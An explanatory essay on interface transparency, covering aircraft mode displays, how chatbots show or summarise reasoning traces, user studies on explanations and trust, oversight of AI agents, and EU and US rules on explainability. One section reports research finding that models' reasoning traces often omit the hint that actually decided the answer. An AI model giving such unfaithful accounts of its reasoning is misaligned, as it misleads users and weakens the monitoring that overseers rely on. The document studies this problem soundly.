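A pilot who doesn't know which mode is active can't tell what "33" means or judge whether it is sensible, however well he understands descents. Hiding a function's existence makes a fault harder to diagnose, because the pilot sees the nose drop but may not know what is pushing it down or how to stop it. The Air Inter crew needed a clear sign of the mode, and the Lion Air crew needed to know that MCAS existed, was active and depended on one sensor, but neither crew needed the equations in the flight computers.

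Decision-support systems can hide information that users need to catch errors. A nurse who sees "60" beside a patient's name might not know whether it is a probability or the patient's rank on today's list. She also might not know if the list omits patients without a blood count. The designer can fix both problems by putting a unit beside the score and adding the note "4 patients not scored". This adds far less to read than a list of coefficients, and it is consistent with the control-room experiments in which operators diagnosed faults better when they could see the state of the plant.

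Aircraft are still an imperfect guide to decision support. MCAS moved the aircraft without the pilots' approval, whereas a risk score has no effect until someone acts on it. A pilot may have seconds to respond while several alarms sound, but a loan officer can usually take a few minutes to look something up. Pilots can also see almost at once whether the aircraft has responded to a correction, while a bank may wait years to learn whether it was right to approve a loan.

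Both aviation cases also had several causes, including mistakes by crews or maintenance staff, so nobody can say how many lives a better display alone would have saved. Because investigators study flights that crashed, their reports don't include an error rate for the many crews who used the same A320 panel safely.

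## Showing, summarising or hiding a language model's reasoning

People who were shown that the apartment model added $350,000 per bathroom saw its real calculation. A large language model calculates with billions of weights, too many for anyone to read. But many models also produce a reasoning trace that reads like a person working through the problem. A doctor who asks a chatbot about two drugs may see the trace, a summary of it or only the answer.

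### What chat products display

Three kinds of text can accompany a model's answer. A trace is text the model writes before it answers and uses as input for the answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, which a second model may write. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and justifies it. All three look like reasons, so users may not know which kind they are reading.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning traces, while DeepSeek makes R1's full trace available.

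OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. The reasons it gave included the user's experience, competitive advantage (a rival can train its own model on published traces) and the chance to monitor the model. OpenAI thought monitoring would work best if it did not train the trace to be presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. Anthropic displayed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, saying this would help people understand and check answers, but warned that the trace might not be accurate. Three months later, it began to summarise the longer traces of its Claude 4 models.

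These reasons mostly concern business, monitoring and convenience. Whether a summary helps anyone notice a wrong answer is a separate question.

### Why a trace may not match the computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its reasoning trace influences the answer because the model bases each new token partly on the text it has already written. But the model can also use something in the question that doesn't appear in the trace.

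In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions to test whether a model's reasoning trace would include what had influenced its answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. A user reading the other traces would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had decided the answer.

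A trace can also help a model without making sense to a reader. Palod and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models reached correct answers even though their traces had no clear meaning. They describe correct traces and correct answers as loosely linked.

A trace can still be worth reading if the reader can check it. Suppose a trace gives 3,500 mg as the dose for a 70 kg patient at 5 mg per kilogram. A nurse can work out that the right figure is 350 mg, whatever the network did internally. But if she can't check the steps, she can only judge how plausible they seem.

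### Five displays of the same kind of answer

Palod and colleagues studied 125 people in roughly that position, high-school graduates who knew some maths, physics and chemistry but probably not enough to solve problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether each of eight answers from R1 was right or wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

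Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different display. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer plus either the full trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing for the answer, or a post-hoc explanation giving arguments for and against it.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
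| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw the full trace judged answers correctly as often as people who saw arguments for and against, but they accepted more of the right answers and rejected fewer of the wrong ones. The paper gives slightly different figures in another table, where trace readers accepted 76.0% of right answers. Combined with their overall accuracy, that implies they rejected about 45% of wrong answers, compared with 53% for people who saw both sides.

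False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw only the answer, which is surprising because the paper warns that explanations create false trust. Showing the trace lowered it from 47.3% to 41.9%, but mainly because people accepted more right answers. They accepted almost as many wrong answers as before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is therefore a better measure of how many errors get past them.

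According to the abstract, arguments for and against were the only display that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support "only", because people shown the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown the answer alone. People shown arguments for and against did accept wrong answers least often, but each group made only about 200 judgements. Chance alone could easily move the difference between two groups by up to ten percentage points, and the main text reports no significance tests.

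The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right 90 times in 100 and people accept answers at the rates in the table. In every 100 answers, replacing the trace with arguments for and against would prevent fewer than one acceptance of a wrong answer, but would add six or seven rejections of right answers. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In practice, people would probably learn to accept more answers from a model this reliable.

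Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not have contributed to the answer.

People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their judgements were right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. A confusing trace may have made people suspicious, or R1 may have written more confusing traces for the problems it got wrong. As in the experiment with plates of food, people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They accepted wrong answers most often with the one-sided explanations, which they rated most helpful.

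The results also varied with how much people said they knew. Those who said they might solve a problem with more time were right 64.0% of the time when shown both sides of the argument and 51.8% when shown the summary. Those who said they could not solve it did best with the full trace, at 58.9%, and those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation. These subgroups are too small to show which display suits specialists, but the differences are a reason not to test an interface for doctors only on people without medical training.

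### Long explanations, confident wording and missing steps

The length of an explanation can, by itself, raise people's confidence in a language model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. In one part of the study, participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations were typically about 60 to 115 words, depending on the model.

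People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, also used for the sepsis models. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached about 0.6. The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low.

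However, matching the wording to the probability did not lead people to choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. People could tell more easily when to doubt the model, but they seldom knew the right answer. Across these experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A doctor who doubts an answer can order a test or ask a colleague, so such wording may be more useful in a hospital than it was in these experiments.

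Readers also find some flaws much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's reasoning about a moral situation described by a picture and a short text. They had removed a necessary step from some examples and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

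| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has no text to point to. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. People who missed an error agreed with the system and trusted it almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

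Confident wording made errors harder to catch. When the text used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. The trust people reported hardly changed with the wording.

These results matter for summaries because summaries shorten a trace by leaving things out. If a summary drops the step where the model assumed that a patient had normal kidneys, the reader has to notice the assumption without seeing it. Park and colleagues removed steps from explanations and did not test product summaries. However, missing steps were also the most common flaw they found in the unedited reasoning of six models.

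A second model could check for missing steps before the user sees the text. In one of Park's tests, the checking model found 31% of the missing steps when the researchers asked it about errors in general. It found 90% when they asked specifically about missing steps, but it also objected to half of the sound explanations.

### Why a graph helped and a plan did not

If people have to find mistakes in a model's steps, the layout should make the steps easy to follow. The results of two experiments on this seem to conflict. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* that a more structured display helped people catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that people located errors best in plain steps, although slightly more of them preferred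 a format that began with a plan.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 125 students, each using one format | 50 people, each using six formats |
| Problems | School maths | School maths, factual questions and logic puzzles |
| Length | 4 to 7 steps | About 4 steps on average |
| What differed | Layout, colours and controls | The text and how it divided the problem |
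| Errors located in ordinary reasoning | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| Errors located in the structured format | 85.2% (graph) | 57.1% (plan first) |

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in four ways. The ordinary version was a block of text. The other three were interactive and had coloured numbers and a summary of the problem at the side. One was a graph that put each quantity in a box and joined the boxes with lines representing calculations, one showed the text a step at a time, and one looked like computer code.

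People correctly judged whether the reasoning was sound in 73.5% of cases with the block of text, 80.6% with single steps, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the graph. The three interactive versions did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from the colours, the summary or seeing fewer words at once rather than from the graph itself.

The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because nine in ten explanations contained an error. Someone who called every explanation wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The share of errors that people located is better evidence because they had to identify the faulty step. The graph's advantage over the block of text was even larger on that measure.

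Lim and colleagues changed the structure of the reasoning itself. The model worked through the problem step by step in the plain version, listed what it would do before doing it in the plan-first version, and divided the problem into smaller questions in a third version. People located 90.5% of errors in the third version, so structure did not always make mistakes harder to find. But both structured formats caused more false alarms than the plain one. People reported an error in 7.7% of correct plain traces, 19.2% of correct plan-first traces and 20.8% of correct traces with smaller questions.

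One of the problems in Zhou's study shows how both results could be true. A bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches, so the floor is 60 inches by 120 inches, or 5 feet by 10 feet, with an area of 50 square feet. Suppose the model converts 60 inches to 6 feet. A graph puts "60 inches" next to "6 feet", so the reader can check that one conversion. A plan adds a few sentences about finding the width, converting it to feet and multiplying. The plan is correct, so reading it takes effort without exposing the mistake, and it may reassure the reader that the method is sound.

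On this account, structure helps when it separates the steps and shows how they connect, but gets in the way when it adds text to check. Length matters too. Lim's plain traces were already short lists of separate steps, closer to Zhou's one-step-at-a-time version than to his block of text, so there was less for a better layout to improve. Neither study tested the long traces that models write for hard problems, where a plan might help readers find their place.

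Lim's numbers come from few judgements. Each person judged each format only once in the error-finding task, and those 50 or so judgements were divided between correct and faulty traces. The difference in false alarms could reflect the answers of about three people. The preference for plans was similarly slight, with 13 people choosing them and 11 choosing plain steps. The 38-point gap in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance. But the model wrote a new text for each format, so some of the gap may reflect wording or where the researchers put the mistakes.

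### Sources and contradictions

A reader who can't follow the reasoning may still be able to check the facts against sources. Fok and Weld considered this kind of checking essential for an explanation to improve decisions.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether people also saw an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

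| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Showing sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction. With no sources or explanation, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

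Every participant saw links to sources with four of the answers, but 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question, and most of them still got it wrong, although the sources were generally accurate.

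Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, gave the answer "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Editing a trace into a smooth summary could remove these contradictions, which are one of the few signs of error that ordinary readers notice.

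An interface can also make sources more or less visible. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. The sources appeared in a list that users had to open, in a card that popped up over each citation, at the foot of each reply, or in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

The sidebar helped only when the chatbot cited many sources. Software scored the essays for critical thinking, and when the chatbot cited few sources, people with the sidebar scored lower than people with the closed list. Each additional citation raised the sidebar group's scores relative to the other group's. For combining evidence from several sources, the two groups' scores are equal at roughly 22 citations per conversation, according to He and Liu's equation, and the average conversation had about 26. Citation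 counts depended on the conversation and were not assigned at random, so more demanding topics or more active users could explain part of this pattern.

People who used the closed list opened sources more often and spent 69 seconds reading them on average, compared with 52 seconds for the sidebar and 23 for the pop-up cards. Making sources easy to glance at may discourage people from reading them. The four displays did not differ significantly in how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was.

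### When the model acts as well as answers

A chatbot's user has one answer to judge, while an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%.

A hospital might use an agent to prepare discharge letters. The agent reads a patient's record, lists the medicines, drafts a letter and sends it to the family doctor once a physician approves it. The interface can show a plan before the agent starts, a log of what it does, and a request for approval before it sends anything.

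A physician who reads the model's plan can stop a bad idea before it does harm, which she can't do by reading a trace afterwards. But the most important fault in a plan may be an omission, such as a missing allergy check, and the people in Park's experiment missed most omissions. The hospital could give her a fixed checklist to compare with the plan, so that a missing allergy check would show up as an unticked item.

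The log shows whether the agent kept to the plan. A line such as "read 3 files" takes a second to read but doesn't show that one file belonged to another patient. Naming the files would show this, but a log with hundreds of names would be as hard to read as a long trace. The software could show the names of the files that affected the letter, collapse the rest and highlight any file from a different patient's record.

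In early 2026, Anthropic changed the standard display of Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files, to show the number of files read instead of their names. Anthropic wanted to reduce clutter, and users could still see the names with a keyboard shortcut. But some users complained that they could no longer see at a glance when the agent was looking in the wrong place and stop it early. Anthropic then adapted a more detailed setting to show the file names. The complaints show what some experienced users wanted to watch, but not whether seeing it helped them catch more mistakes.

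If the agent takes 30 actions for each letter and asks the physician to approve all of them, she will probably start approving without reading, much as staff at Duke dismissed most of their old sepsis alerts. If only three of the actions are hard to undo, the agent could ask about those and log the rest. Each request also has to contain what she needs to judge it. "Send the letter?" is much less useful than the recipient's name, the list of medicines and a note that the kidney test is four days old.

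Even with a good log, a physician who approves the last step of a 30-step task has to judge work she did not follow as it happened. The nuclear operators who supervised whole automated procedures were in much the same position.

Users may also need to know which model answered them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer, but did not make clear which one had answered. Many users complained that the answers had become worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a fault in the switching had made GPT-5 seem less capable, and promised to show more clearly which model was responding. Without that information, someone who got a poor answer could not tell whether the slower model had failed or had never received the question. The model's name takes only a few words to show and, like the active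 mode on the A320's panel, can change what the user should do next.

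## Whether users can answer for decisions whose basis was hidden

When a physician approves a discharge letter written by an AI agent, her name goes on it, even if she couldn't follow the 30 steps the agent took to write it. If the letter gives a wrong dose and the patient is harmed, the hospital will ask her why she approved it. Some people argue that she shouldn't have to answer for a mistake she had no way of seeing.

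One argument that users can't answer for such decisions relies on the old idea that people deserve blame only if they could have known they were making a mistake and could have acted differently. A display that hides the basis of a recommendation can leave users unable to know they are making a mistake. An emergency physician who hears "high risk" over the telephone is free to decide against treatment, but she can't tell whether the score reflects a change in the patient or a mistyped temperature. On this view, the developers who designed the display or the hospital that bought it are responsible for the error.

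The argument doesn't excuse everything a user does. The physician can examine the patient even if the screen hides information. If she has time to do so and doesn't, she is responsible for that.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defines the term as the misattribution of responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation.

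One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. By her account, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, including a poorly designed control room, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor without human failures.

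Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Many American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

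Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that people looking for someone to blame tend to stop at the person nearest the accident and overlook the designers, managers and regulators. Rules can encourage this. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

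Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Its display showed an error and no delivered dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Their only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. She points out that these accidents took months of inquiries to come to light.

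The comparison suggests that users are most exposed to blame when they see enough of a model to appear in control of a decision but too little to control it. For example, a physician shown a short list of factors beside a sepsis score could appear to have reviewed the model's reasoning, even though she could not have judged from the list whether the score was right.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how people perceived blame, not who was legally liable. Her cases show that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often it happens to doctors or loan officers who follow a model's advice.

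### Instruments and specialists

Professionals already answer for decisions based on things they can't inspect. A doctor who treats a patient for high potassium has not looked inside the laboratory's analyser, and a family doctor who acts on a radiologist's report may be unable to read the scan. If this is acceptable, someone who follows a model can't be excused just because its workings were hidden.

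But both cases depend on somebody else accepting part of the responsibility. The laboratory tests its analyser on samples with known contents, and the doctor can order a second test. The radiologist can explain the report and could lose their licence. The laboratory answers for a wrong potassium figure, while the doctor answers for how she used it, including whether she ignored a good reason to doubt it.

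The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the work in a similar way in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It treats software that calculates a potassium level from an analyser's signal as a medical device, and the resulting figure as ordinary medical information, which clinicians and other software can use.

A hidden model can have the same standing as a laboratory test if somebody has measured its error rate on similar patients, somebody other than the user answers for its output, and the user has another way to check a doubtful result. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did not meet this standard when hospitals adopted it, because nobody had published an independent validation. Nurses also couldn't question it about a particular patient, the way they could question a radiologist.

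### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, such as banks or hospitals, which use them. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires providers to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where relevant, how to interpret its output.

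Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The provider has to design it so that they can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

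Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires the screen to show a model's weights. Much of the information Article 13 requires would fit on a document like Duke's Model Facts label, but it goes to the deployer, so a bank could receive full instructions that its loan officers never read. Article 14 does more for the loan officer but doesn't specify how to meet its requirements, so a bank might try to address automation bias with a general reminder in a training course. The apartment-price experiments support more specific warnings, because warning people about an unusual layout made them correct the model more.

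Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or triage emergency patients. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. If Nadia's bank were in the EU, the earlier date would apply to its software.

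### What a refused customer can demand

People affected by a decision have separate rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret.

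An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the person assessed had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also could not use the complexity of its calculation to justify giving no explanation.

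The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Participants in Xuan's study often misread explanations of this kind, called counterfactual explanations, so a company should test them on the people who will receive them. The court objected to complexity, so its ruling doesn't exclude every formula. A lender using a six-item points score could probably show a customer the whole calculation.

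A company can't automatically refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. If it believes that a secret is at risk, it has to give the disputed information, such as a formula, to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

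This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but that may include some decision support. The same court had ruled in *SCHUFA* in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule may therefore cover a lender's system even when a loan officer makes the final decision, if the officer nearly always follows the score.

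### The FDA's condition for clinicians

American law has no general requirement that medical software explain itself to clinicians, but it exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of directing it. The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software.

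In its January 2026 guidance, which is not binding, the FDA recommends giving the clinician:

- the software's purpose and intended patients
- the inputs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

These recommendations apply whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA also advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and make further detail available, an approach known as progressive disclosure. A note that a patient has no blood count would fit the last item on the list. The list does not include a model's weights, although the FDA thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient.

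No display meets the condition if the decision is urgent, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still oversee it as a device. A sepsis alert would probably fail the condition for the same reason. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), so developers still have to guess which decisions count.

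The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this claim. Jabbour's experiment with biased models gives stronger evidence that clinicians follow bad advice, although it didn't test the effect of urgency.

Software that fails the condition is still legal, but its developer has to meet the requirements for medical devices, so the regulator does some of the checking that the clinician has no time to do. This is close to London's position.

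Software can pass even if clinicians don't review the basis for its advice, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let them do. The FDA asks for usability tests only in some cases, and in Spillner's experiment people often skimmed the explanations. A developer could therefore avoid device regulation because a clinician is able to check the advice, and the clinician could take the blame for not checking it. The exemption doesn't determine who would be liable in court, but it could help create the kind of crumple zone that Elish describes.

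### Disclosure in American health records

Another federal rule, HTI-1, briefly required software to give clinicians access to information about predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. HTI-1 required certified systems to provide "source attributes" for decision-support tools by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, funding source, intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by opening further detail, or through a link.

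In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, often called the "model card" rules. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulation policy, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

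Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes every source-attribute requirement for decision-support tools and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Developers may still owe hospitals information under their contracts, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their duties under FDA rules and anti-discrimination law as well.

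ONC had a point about the evidence, since even the designers of Duke's label said it still needed rigorous testing. But improving a nurse's decisions is only one way a model card can be useful. Before buying a model, a hospital committee can use the card to find out what data the developer used, even if no nurse ever opens the card. Without a federal requirement, a hospital has to negotiate for this information, and a small hospital may have less power to insist on it than a large one.

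### The user, the affected person and the auditor

These rules serve people with different needs. The user has to decide what to do with one output, often quickly, so she needs to know its meaning, its limits and any fact that might change her decision. The affected person usually learns about the decision afterwards and needs reasons that he can understand and challenge. An auditor looks for errors across many cases and needs the data, the results and a way to run the model.

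In Ahmed's loan application, Nadia is the user, and an auditor might work for the bank or a regulator. None of the following disclosures would be enough for all three people.

| What the bank discloses | Nadia | Ahmed | The auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rejected: four active loans, maximum three" | Can look up the current limit | Can object that the limit is now five | Sees one mistake, but not how many others there are |
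| "With three active loans, you would have qualified" | Learns what changed the result, but not where the limit came from | Gets a clear reason, but might repay a loan unnecessarily | Cannot tell whether the rule is lawful |
| Error rates for last year's applicants | Learns how far to trust the system in general | Does not learn why the bank refused him | Can find groups with unusual results, but not the cause |
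| The complete model and its data | Has no time to study it | Does not get an intelligible explanation | Can change one fact at a time and test the effect |

The sentence about three active loans might satisfy the European court, because it tells Ahmed what would have changed the result. It would still leave out the most important fact, that the bank is applying an old rule. A misleading surrogate could do more damage, and the auditor could expose it only if the bank had kept the version of the model that assessed Ahmed.

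An auditor who wants to judge Nadia's conduct as well as the software's performance also needs a record of what her screen showed. The model's log might contain the date of the lending rule even though the interface never displayed it. An auditor who read only the log could conclude that Nadia had ignored a warning. In the hospital, the physician heard the risk category over the telephone, so a copy of the nurse's screen would not show what the physician knew. The nurse would have to write down what she told the physician, including any warning.
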